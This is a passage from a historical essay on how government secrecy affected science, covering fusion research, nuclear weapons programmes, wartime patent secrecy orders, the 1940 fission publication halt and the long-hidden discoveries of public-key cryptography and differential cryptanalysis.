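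In December 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released most of the classified research on inertial fusion, which laser fusion scientists had been asking for. The detailed results of the underground tests stayed secret.

The programme did not get much better at forecasting its own progress. Livermore began building the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, in 1997. By 2000 the laboratory expected to finish it six years late at a cost of $3.3 billion, according to Laser Focus World's *Government officials still arguing over National Ignition Facility price tag*. GAO investigated again and found that officials had knowingly played down the project's technical problems and altered an outside contractor's evaluation to make it more favourable, according to a summary by the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

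The laser was ready in 2009, and Livermore planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. It missed the date because the capsules gave off far less energy than its computer models had predicted. It achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when the fuel released 3.15 megajoules after the laser had delivered 2.05.

Classification is hard to blame for the missed forecast, since most of the field had been open for almost twenty years. Three decades of secrecy may have left the laboratories too attached to their own models, but nobody has separated that effect from the difficulty of the physics. The outcome also counts against Mascheroni, because ignition took about a fiftieth of the energy he had thought necessary for a sustained reaction, and the Academy's cleared panel came much closer than he did.

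Research on magnetic fusion, which uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas in place, became public much earlier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all begun it in secret. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described his country's work in a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. By a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, the three governments had released nearly all of their work on it.

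Britain made its best-known fusion mistake in the middle of this change. In January 1958 Harwell announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion by heating gas to millions of degrees. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 per cent certain. The main evidence was that the machine gave off neutrons, as fusion would. Lyman Spitzer, who led the fusion work at Princeton, observed that known physics could not explain such high temperatures. Another group at Harwell, under Basil Rose, then measured the neutrons' energies and found they did not fit a uniformly hot gas. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

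Harwell's own staff made the decisive measurement, so a secret laboratory could in principle have corrected the error just as quickly. Openness may even have encouraged the mistake, since the press was eager for a triumph. But it also let foreign physicists question the result immediately, and allowed the retraction to reach everyone who had heard the claim.

Ten years later, openness helped to confirm a Soviet fusion result. In 1968 Lev Artsimovich reported that a new type of machine, the tokamak, had heated electrons to about ten million degrees. Many Western physicists doubted the result, partly because the Soviet team had measured the temperature indirectly. Artsimovich invited scientists from Britain's Culham laboratory to check. They took their own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures in 1969. Princeton soon converted its largest fusion machine into a tokamak, and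 the design came to dominate the field.

Los Alamos had similarly checked the X-ray laser by measuring it with a different instrument. Both checks required independent equipment and access to the experiment, so reading a report would not have been enough. The tokamak check took about a year, only somewhat less than the X-ray laser check, but it had a much larger effect because physicists everywhere could read the measurements and change their own plans.

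### Substitutes for open review

The United States founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) is the most thorough assessment of how well such rivalry works. It covered Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and their components. During the Cold War, teams from Los Alamos and Livermore regularly competed, and nuclear tests showed whether their designs worked. Formal peer review was less common then, but it became much more important after testing stopped in 1992.

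The committee concluded that review at all three laboratories was mostly "healthy and robust". It credited much of this to independent teams working on the same problem by different methods, and it urged Los Alamos and Livermore to keep separate design capabilities. In the formula, a second team using different methods lowers c, which extra staff at the first laboratory would not do.

The committee also warned that a group made up only of insiders may be so close to a technology that it misses subtle weaknesses. It wanted Sandia to bring more outside experts into its reviews. It also found that Los Alamos and Livermore mostly lacked written guidance on when a review was needed or what to do with the findings.

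The National Academies committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear example. This is limited reassurance, because without nuclear tests, a flaw that every reviewer missed might never be found. The committee also found few cases in which review led to a major change of course, partly, it thought, because the designers were good and usually right. It suggested that the greatest benefit might come before the reviewers arrived, since designers often found their own mistakes while preparing to defend their work. If so, the formula understates the value of review, because it counts only the errors that reviewers catch.

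Rivalry can also hinder criticism. In the 2000s the two design laboratories competed to design a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The organisers did not let experts from each laboratory examine the other's ideas before both presented their final designs to the government, so the experts could not criticise the designs while they could still change. The committee found that this reduced the value of the exercise and left deep resentment.

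JASON, a group of mainly academic scientists with security clearances, offers another kind of check. Its members have advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960, and most of their careers do not depend on a weapons laboratory. JASON reviewed the X-ray laser in September 1985 and concluded that the measurements were unsound, but Livermore's own reviewer had reached that conclusion in June. JASON was more useful on laser fusion, judging in 2005 that early attempts at ignition might succeed but probably would not, seven years before Livermore missed its target.

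JASON is small, however, and it studies what its sponsors ask it to. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with the group, which kept going only because the nuclear weapons agency took over as sponsor. Advisers who can lose their funding this way are less independent than university critics who need nobody's permission.

The American Physical Society, the professional body for physicists, tried a temporary version of the same approach. With the government's agreement, it assembled a panel with access to classified material to study laser and beam weapons. The panel's report, released in 1987, found that many of the physical ideas behind the X-ray laser still needed validation. It gave Congress and the public an independent judgement that no uncleared group could have supplied. The panel took about 18 months to write the report, and security officials took roughly seven more months to clear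 a public version.

Classified journals try to reproduce ordinary academic review inside classified programmes. The *Journal of Defense Research* began publishing refereed papers in 1969, and a panel of the Defense Science Board (1985) described it as the only classified journal of its kind. Its referees were selective, rejecting 32 per cent of papers and accepting only 20 per cent without changes. But the journal printed only about 1,200 copies, of which around 36 went to the Department of Energy's laboratories, and it carried nothing classified above Secret.

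The journal also conflicted with need-to-know, since its purpose was to show people work outside their own projects. In 1984 a Pentagon review board recommended closing it, partly because it saw the journal as a security risk. A security official had complained that its circulation violated the spirit of need-to-know. The Defense Science Board's panel replied that the journal had been involved in no known security violations and was the most effective way to avoid repeating old work. The Deputy Secretary of Defense kept it open. The panel met once, and its members were defence researchers, many of whom knew the journal. It gave no example of an error the journal had helped correct.

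All these arrangements need able people inside the classified world. The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force heard that secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant scientists. One member predicted that American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre" if the trend lasted another ten years. The task force thought that isolation and limited accountability to scientific peers contributed to the decline. It also thought special access rules were a greater handicap than they had been during the Second World War. Most of the best scientists then worked full-time on secret projects, and even a restricted programme could draw on varied talent. By 1970 many of the best were in universities and would at most advise part-time.

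The task force gave no recruitment figures, and it wrote during the Vietnam War, when many academics objected to military research for reasons unrelated to classification. Its prediction does not seem to have come true. In 2015 the National Academies committee described the laboratories' research teams as "really quite good". The committee was more worried that within about a decade nobody on the design staff would have hands-on experience designing or testing a nuclear weapon, but it attributed this to the end of testing and the lack of new designs.

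## How much work did secrecy repeat or prevent?

Secrecy keeps results from people who could use them as well as from reviewers. The work that those people repeat or never start is hard to count, partly because scientists repeat each other's work even without secrecy, and only repetition above that ordinary level is due to secrecy. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of Quist's handbook, describes an example from the spring of 1939, when fission research was still almost entirely open. Within a few weeks of one another, three groups in three countries each estimated how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits.

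Classification is meant to make an enemy repeat the work, but it wastes effort when a government's own agencies or allies have to repeat it.

### The Navy's uranium plant

In March 1939 Ross Gunn, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, obtained $1,500 to study uranium as a power source for submarines, almost seven months before President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's letter about the possibility of a bomb. Gunn interested a young physicist, Philip Abelson, in enriching uranium, according to Ahern (2003), an archivist who reconstructed the project from the Navy's papers. Abelson chose liquid thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference to separate light uranium from heavy. A plant of this kind was simple and quick to build, but it used enormous amounts of steam.

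The Navy soon lost contact with the main programme. By early 1942 the laboratory no longer received reports from the committee overseeing uranium research. That March Roosevelt ordered the Army to run the bomb project without the Navy, on the advice of Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime research office and had clashed with the admiral in charge of the laboratory. Abelson had invented a practical way to make the uranium compound that several enrichment methods needed, and the Navy had shared it freely. In October 1943 Groves refused to supply the Navy with the compound. He relented, but the Army then told the War Production Board to withhold it, and Gunn spent months getting that order reversed.

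The Army's advisers did examine Abelson's method. According to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, a history from the US Energy Department's technical information office, a review early in 1943 recommended expanding the work, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion, a rival method that scientists understood better. This was reasonable, because the reviewers were considering whether Abelson's method could do all of the uranium enrichment, and a plant that did so could not have produced anything before 1946.

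By the spring of 1944 both of the Army's enrichment plants were in trouble. Oppenheimer looked at two-year-old reports of Abelson's work and got newer information through William Parsons, a naval officer at Los Alamos. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalled being told to bring a summary of his project to the balcony of the Warner Theatre one evening, where he gave it to Parsons. In late April Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that the Navy's method could enrich uranium slightly and that one of the Army's plants could then finish the enrichment. Groves, who was not up to date on the Navy's progress, quickly agreed to look into it. He collected the Navy's blueprints on 26 June. The first part of a much larger copy was running at Oak Ridge by mid-September, and the whole plant by March 1945.

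Estimates of what the method contributed differ widely. According to Abelson's 1946 history, Manhattan Project officials credited the Oak Ridge plant with shortening the war by at least eight days. Years later, Gunn thought the Navy's method had brought the bomb forward by a year, and his former director, Admiral Harold Bowen, said two years. Both men were defending their own programme, and their figures are hard to believe because the plant ran at full scale for only about five months before the war ended.

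The delay in building the plant may have set back the Army's accumulation of enough uranium for a bomb by weeks, or perhaps a few months. The Army needed about nine months to get from its June 1944 review to full operation. If it had started a year earlier, the plant would have been ready in the spring of 1944, roughly when the first Army plant that could use its output was starting up. Oppenheimer thought slightly enriched feed could raise that second plant's production by 30 to 40 per cent.

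Secrecy was only one cause of the delay. Groves wrote in his memoir that he could not explain why nobody had thought of it a year earlier, and supposed that everyone had been looking for a single process to make the final product (quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The basic apparatus is a column*, 2025). But one of the Army's own advisers had suggested in early 1943 that Abelson's method might replace the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant, and the committee had turned the idea down. Ahern mostly blames the services' different aims. The Navy wanted submarine engines, and the Army, which believed it was racing Germany, did not want to give up staff and materials. The harm from secrecy probably came after the committee's decision, because few of the people who might have reopened the question knew how far Abelson had got.

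The two services repeated little of each other's work. Abelson's method was different from the Army's, and the Navy spent less than $2 million on it, about a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Gunn was unwilling to pay for research that the Army might already have done, so need-to-know rules prevented some work instead of causing duplication. By Ahern's account, secrecy also delayed the Navy's submarine reactor programme until 1947, because Groves would not release information after the war without higher authority. Gunn and Abelson thought they could have had a power reactor running by then without the delay, but they tended to be optimistic. In March 1946 Abelson and two colleagues predicted that a nuclear submarine would take only about two years, but the Navy did not commission its first, the *Nautilus*, until 1954.

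### Britain's bomb and the hydrogen bombs

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project under a secret agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in 1943. The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the partnership, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb alone. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work. Wartime need-to-know rules largely determined what Britain had to repeat. Its scientists had seen much of the bomb's design, but the Americans had kept them away from the plants that made plutonium. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957.

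Congress relaxed the Act in the summer of 1958, and the two countries signed a defence agreement on 3 July. When their weapon scientists met in August and September, they found that they had independently worked out the same basic physics of the hydrogen bomb. The British had some ideas that interested the Americans, who had run many more tests and were well ahead in making weapons small and light. Britain then dropped its own design for a high-yield warhead and adapted an American one.

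Britain's repeated work gained it access to American weapon designs. The 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share those designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" by itself, so Britain had to repeat much of the American work to qualify.

Five countries eventually developed hydrogen bombs:

| Country | First atomic test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
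|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

The programmes were not fully independent. The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas about the hydrogen bomb, although these turned out to be a dead end. French participants later recalled that a British scientist had confirmed they were on the right track. Still, each country did most of the work itself. The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force observed that elaborate secrecy in the United States and the Soviet Union had not delayed Britain or China for long.

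Most of this repetition was not a loss to the United States, which wanted its rivals to spend years and money on the problem and did not want France to have nuclear weapons either. Britain's effort was the exception, because the two governments were close allies and later shared the results anyway.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it. This lets strangers communicate securely, as shoppers and online stores now do.

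Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis showed in January 1970 that it was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all three results secret.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in 1977 with a method equivalent to Cocks's and published it in full in February 1978. GCHQ disclosed its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

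The open researchers therefore repeated work that was three to seven years old, and nearly all the public benefit came from their repetition. GCHQ made little use of its discovery. Its researchers do not seem to have thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Diffie and Hellman described them in their first paper. The larger group of people who could read the published work found uses for the idea that its first inventors had missed.

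The lost years may not have mattered much, because computers of the early 1970s were too slow for these methods to be widely used, and few people outside governments and banks needed them. Open researchers also duplicated work. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, began developing a related idea in 1974 without knowing about Diffie and Hellman's work. The three were soon in contact, but Cocks and the MIT group could not compare notes for 20 years.

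### When a second attempt is insurance

Duplication can also be useful. If two independent teams each have a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. The Navy used this argument for Abelson's plant, which the laboratory proposed in June 1943 as "insurance against the complete failure of the Manhattan Project".

How much the second team adds depends on how independent it really is. Suppose each team succeeds with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success is

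$$1-(1-p)^2-\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Teams that share their results will probably each do better, but they are also more likely to adopt the same wrong idea. The numbers below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Arrangement | Each team's chance (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, different methods | 50% | 0 | 75% |
| Isolated, similar methods | 50% | 0.6 | 60% |
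| Sharing results | 60% | 0.5 | 72% |
| Sharing results | 65% | 0.5 | 76% |

If sharing raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, it must also raise each team's chance of success to about 63 per cent to make up for the lost independence. So isolation can be the better choice when the teams have little to teach each other. But it is a bad choice when they would have chosen the same method anyway, because they give up each other's help and gain little independence.

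Secrecy is also an awkward way to get independent attempts. The Manhattan Project deliberately pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, and a separate plutonium route, under a single management that could move money and people between them. Los Alamos and Livermore later competed on weapon designs for the same government. In both cases someone in charge could see all the attempts. Abelson's plant did end up serving as a backup, but the Army could use it only after Oppenheimer found out how the work was going.

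The argument also applies only while the problem is unsolved. Once Cocks had his method in 1973, further searching added nothing to the chance that somebody would find one. The Stanford and MIT researchers had to search because they could not know about his method. In 1947 the British government already knew that a bomb was possible, so its programme was more insurance against the Americans refusing to help than a second attempt at a problem that might have no solution.

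### Inventions that nobody followed up

Work that never happened leaves no records, so for a long time the evidence was mostly opinion. Gross (2022) measured some of it in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The penalty for disobeying soon rose to up to two years in prison, and there was no appeal. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25. In radar and cryptography, more than half of the applications in the worst-affected year became secret.

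Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Patents that had been secret later received more than one and a half times as many citations from other patents as was typical for their field and year. Gross instead compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. For each year, Gross compared secret patents with others in the same technical class, then checked whether the gap differed for those that had been secret longer. As a further check, he used about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to keep secret.

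Longer secrecy reduced later invention, at least for some firms. Among companies without contracts from the wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, relative to comparable patents. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not restrict showed no such pattern. Citations by the firm that owned the patent didn't show it either, as expected, since a secrecy order could not hide an invention from its owner. The loss appeared in patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, so inventors seem to have lost a generation of follow-up work without losing the original idea.

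Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. When a large share of a firm's patent applications in a field were made secret, the firm was less likely to patent in that field after the war, until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues in 1944 or 1946. By 1949, there was no significant difference between these terms and other new ones.

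Gross found no detectable loss of citations for the research office's own contractors. These contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to other firms, especially military suppliers, so controlled sharing may have prevented much of the damage. But they also had a government customer and more contact with other wartime researchers, and Gross could not separate the effects of these three advantages.

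This is the strongest evidence in the record that compulsory secrecy prevents work, though it has limits. The orders blocked patent rights and sales as well as information, so some of the damage came from inventors losing the chance to make money. Patents listed their citations only from 1947, so the citation data miss the earliest follow-up work. Gross also excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, most of which stayed secret after 1945. He could not tell whether total invention fell, since the most heavily restricted fields were growing quickly both before and after the war. The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret, since new terms from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended.

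### Science cut in two after 1914

The First World War is a test case that doesn't involve patents. It cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary, and an Allied boycott kept them apart for years afterwards. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) that citations to recent foreign research fell after 1914 and that the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar.

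Iaria and colleagues, who studied the years from 1914 to 1926, then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading work from their own country. The war's general disruption should have affected both groups, but the scientists who lost their foreign sources became less productive by comparison. Their output of research good enough to earn a Nobel Prize nomination declined steeply. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer that later appeared in patents.

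Iaria and colleagues found that scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research suffered twice the decline of those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. If the same is true of classification, the number of classified documents will be a poor measure of the damage, because a few important results could account for most of it. Wartime patent officers chose unusually important inventions to keep secret for this reason.

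However, the boycott was much broader than classification usually is. It separated whole scientific communities, including people whose research had no military use, and interrupted visits, correspondence and the supply of journals. The study is good evidence that losing access to other people's results reduces new work. It does not show how much new work a narrow restriction would prevent, or how much secrecy hinders cleared scientists who can still read everything published outside.

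### What happened when governments released research

Declassification should offer a natural experiment, an unplanned chance to compare what happened with and without secrecy. The 1970 task force reasoned this way. It cited the release of wartime microwave and computing research in 1946, and said that progress on nuclear reactors accelerated remarkably at home and abroad after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. It also doubted that transistors would have developed so successfully if the research had not been essentially open.

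The task force gave no figures for these claims, and other things changed at the same time. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and operate reactors, which gave them a new reason to invest just as the information became available. Computing and microwave electronics had customers and trained engineers left over from the war. The transistor was never classified and later released, so there is no before and after to compare. Quist repeats the claim about microwaves and computing but adds no data.

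A proper test would compare similar fields that the government opened at different times, or follow one group of inventions released on the same day after different periods of secrecy. Gross did the second, with a sample that included radar and other electronics. He found that longer secrecy held back later invention for some firms, which makes the task force's claim about 1946 more believable. But his results do not support the task force's conclusion that openness greatly increased the American lead. The reactor claim still rests on the judgement of experienced people who had watched the events.

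### Spending on security

Governments can measure what they pay for guards, safes, background checks and document reviews far better than they can measure the research lost to secrecy. According to Quist, classification cost about $5.2 billion in the US in fiscal year 2000, of which the government spent $4.3 billion and its contractors $0.9 billion.

The government spent only about 5 per cent of its total, $213 million, on managing classification, which includes deciding what to keep secret. It spent another $231 million, also about 5 per cent, on managing declassification. Quist suggests that spending more on the original decisions might reduce the total. Reviewing old technical documents is expensive because the reviewer has to work out why they were classified.

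These sums are probably the smallest of the losses from secrecy, although nobody can prove that without figures for the others. Quist thinks errors that get past weak peer review may be among the most expensive consequences of classification. The budget figures leave out those errors, the months Gunn spent trying to get uranium from the Army, and the inventions nobody followed up. Even without counting the money, the 1970 task force thought the government could usefully cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent.

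## What did secrecy achieve, and for how long?

Governments accept the costs of secrecy because they expect it to hold back their rivals. The best-known success is the American physicists' decision in 1940 to stop publishing on fission, which historians long credited with helping to keep Germany from building a reactor.

### The papers withheld in 1940

Leo Szilard's first attempt to persuade physicists not to publish their fission research, in 1939, nearly succeeded. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs it from letters, telegrams and interviews. By early April, Szilard and his friends had the support of leading British physicists and the main American groups, but not of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. The French doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, and they needed to publish first to get money for nuclear power research. They had also seen American news reports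 that made the key facts seem public already. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

The second attempt at secrecy went better. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his calculations on how to make a reactor work. That spring Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson of Columbia University measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as their reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him not to publish it. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper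 that pointed towards plutonium as a bomb material. Gregory Breit's review committee came too late to stop Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson from publishing a closely related paper in June. In Germany Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had an idea similar to Turner's that July, so withholding Turner's paper gained little time.

The graphite figure seems to have mattered much more. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist says in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* only that German efforts might have been significantly different, but makes the stronger claim elsewhere in the handbook that German research would probably have been more successful.

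Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and disagree. The Germans would have learned little from the withheld figure, because Werner Heisenberg had predicted almost the same value in December 1939. The figure was also probably wrong. Errors in the Columbia experiment made graphite look better than it was, and a repeat in 1942 gave a less favourable result. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary from EPJ, the journal that published the research, says that similar tests in January 1941 discouraged both Bothe in Germany and Fermi in the United States.

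The Germans also found out what was wrong with Bothe's test without American help. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen reported that the graphite contained impurities that absorbed neutrons. An Army review in February 1942 took the impurities into account but judged it practically impossible to make anything purer. By then the Army wanted only research that would be useful in the foreseeable future. The Americans solved the same problem by finding an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and taking over a manufacturer's production. Germany had lost its American imports in January 1940 and was short of coke, from which graphite is made, even for its steelworks.

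So publication might have led German physicists to question Bothe's result a few months earlier, but it would not have given them pure graphite. However, a manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant a treatment that would not have removed the most harmful impurity. If they are right, the most famous success of scientific secrecy achieved very little. Germany's own secrecy may also have done some harm, since the Army distributed reports on a need-to-know basis and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's findings directly.

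The silence also affected countries that became American allies. Weart notes that British researchers followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water, and that Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously.

### What the silence told Soviet physicists

When a busy field stops publishing, outsiders can guess why. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the American journal *Physical Review* that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. The discovery was important, but nobody in the United States responded. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library and found that they had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet programme.

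Flerov guessed correctly, but his letter was probably not decisive. Soviet agents had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and Moscow did not approve a small programme until September 1942. The missing papers may mainly have made the agents' reports easier to believe. Secrecy reveals less if journals keep publishing harmless papers, and Breit's committee did allow some.

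### What the spies saved

The Soviet Union learned far more from spies than from the absence of published papers. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet agents collected about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, although fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American one.

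The historian David Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which means that the spies saved two or three years. This is an expert's judgement and isn't based on a calculation. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that they saved so much time, because Soviet scientists laboriously rechecked what they received. He thinks the spies certainly reduced the scientists' uncertainty. Two independent sources supplied the same design, which made it unlikely that the Americans had planted it. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so the spies probably saved some time.

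Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union took longer than the United States had. The Americans needed about three years from the Army's takeover in June 1942 to their first test. The Soviet programme, in a country devastated by the war, took four years after Stalin made it a top priority in August 1945. Britain took more than five and a half years from its decision to build a bomb, even with the help of Los Alamos veterans. Much of the time in each country evidently went into mining uranium and building plants, which no document could replace.

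The United States also published some useful information. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves hoped the report would make clear what people could and could not discuss. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to methods that worked and problems they would have to solve.

Groves later said his security system had aimed mainly to prevent leaks and indiscretions rather than to find disloyal staff. It kept the project secret from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. The spies who supplied the bomb design worked at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to relax compartmentalisation. The freer discussion that helped the laboratory find its mistakes may also have let a spy there learn more. But Fuchs, one of the spies, was a theorist working on the bomb itself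 and would have known a great deal under any rules.

### A code-breaking method kept for 16 years

Some secrets last much longer. In the early 1970s IBM was designing a cipher, a method of scrambling messages, that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 the designers had discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, on such ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the scrambled versions. Some differences between them appear more often than they would by chance, and these patterns give clues to the secret key.

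IBM made its cipher resistant to the attack and told the public nothing about it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, also knew the method. Around 1990 two academics in Israel, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered it independently and published it. They noticed that IBM's cipher, by then a government standard, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained that the resistance was deliberate. He said IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because publication would have weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography.

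This is better evidence for secrecy than the graphite story. The method was valuable, very few people knew it, and outsiders took about 16 years to find it. Users of the American standard were protected against the attack without knowing about it. But secrecy also kept IBM and the NSA from explaining some of the cipher's design choices, and critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness. In the 1980s, some civilian designers who did not know about the attack produced ciphers that it later broke easily. It is still secret whether the NSA used the method to read foreign messages and, if so, how much it learned.

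### How long secrets last

Besides its one-year limit for vital secrets, the Defense Science Board's 1970 task force guessed that tightly controlled information in general would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. The covering letter, however, called it unlikely that secrets would last that long.

The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose that every secret has the same constant chance of getting out, whether through spying, a leak or independent discovery, and that secrets last five years on average. The share that survives for t years is then

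$$S(t)=e^{-t/5}$$

If secrets lasted five years on average and the risk of exposure were constant, about 18 per cent would get out in the first year, which is a high risk for anything vital. About 37 per cent would still be secret after five years and 4 per cent after 16, so a few could last for decades. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, since rivals look hardest for the most valuable information.

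The task force relied on its members' experience and a few examples, and did not list any secrets with the dates on which others learned them. It claimed that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb could work. The table compares its guesses with some of the better-documented cases.

| Secret | How it ended | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
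| American plutonium bomb design | Spies gave it to the Soviet Union | Months |
| Practical public-key method at GCHQ, 1973 | MIT researchers found it independently | About 4 years |
| Columbia's carbon measurement, 1940 | Germany surrendered without learning it | At least 5 years |
| Idea of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, 1970 | Stanford researchers published it | Nearly 7 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM, 1974 | Academics published it | About 16 years |

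These are famous cases, so their average means little. But they suggest that the task force was too pessimistic about how long an idea can stay secret when rivals have no particular reason to look for it. Mathematicians in 1974 had no sign that a general attack on modern ciphers could be found, whereas everyone knew after August 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible.

The Defense Science Board's task force thought that secrecy protected some kinds of information better than others. Capable researchers can easily rediscover a scientific result once they decide it is worth the trouble. Detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques are harder to reproduce, and the task force compared them to a company's trade secrets. It recommended leaving research and most early development open, and protecting a weapon most strictly while engineers prepared it for production. After deployment, too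 many people would know about the weapon for tight secrecy to be realistic. The task force also recommended that most secrets expire automatically after one to five years. War plans could stay secret longer, because releasing them would not speed up anyone's research.

The advice has practical appeal because a government with fewer secrets can protect them better. But the task force also warned that classification might sometimes hide information more effectively from America's friends than from its enemies. That could happen because allies tend to respect rules that hostile intelligence services ignore.

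### Secrecy as a barrier to new nuclear states

Many scientists doubted from the start that secrecy could stop other countries from building a bomb. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. The War Department objected. Meanwhile, former Manhattan Project scientists were arguing that there was "no secret to be kept".

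In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which it asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. The experiment suggested that secrecy about design would not stop a country with trained physicists. But the task was easier than a real programme, because laboratory staff supplied calculated results for any tests the team proposed, and nobody had to produce the materials or build anything.

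The United States and several allies classified their research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, from about 1960. The nuclear policy scholar Scott Kemp examined the countries that had developed centrifuges and concluded in 2014 that most had succeeded largely on their own. He considered secrecy and export controls weak barriers, and thought that a government's reasons for wanting or not wanting a bomb mattered more.

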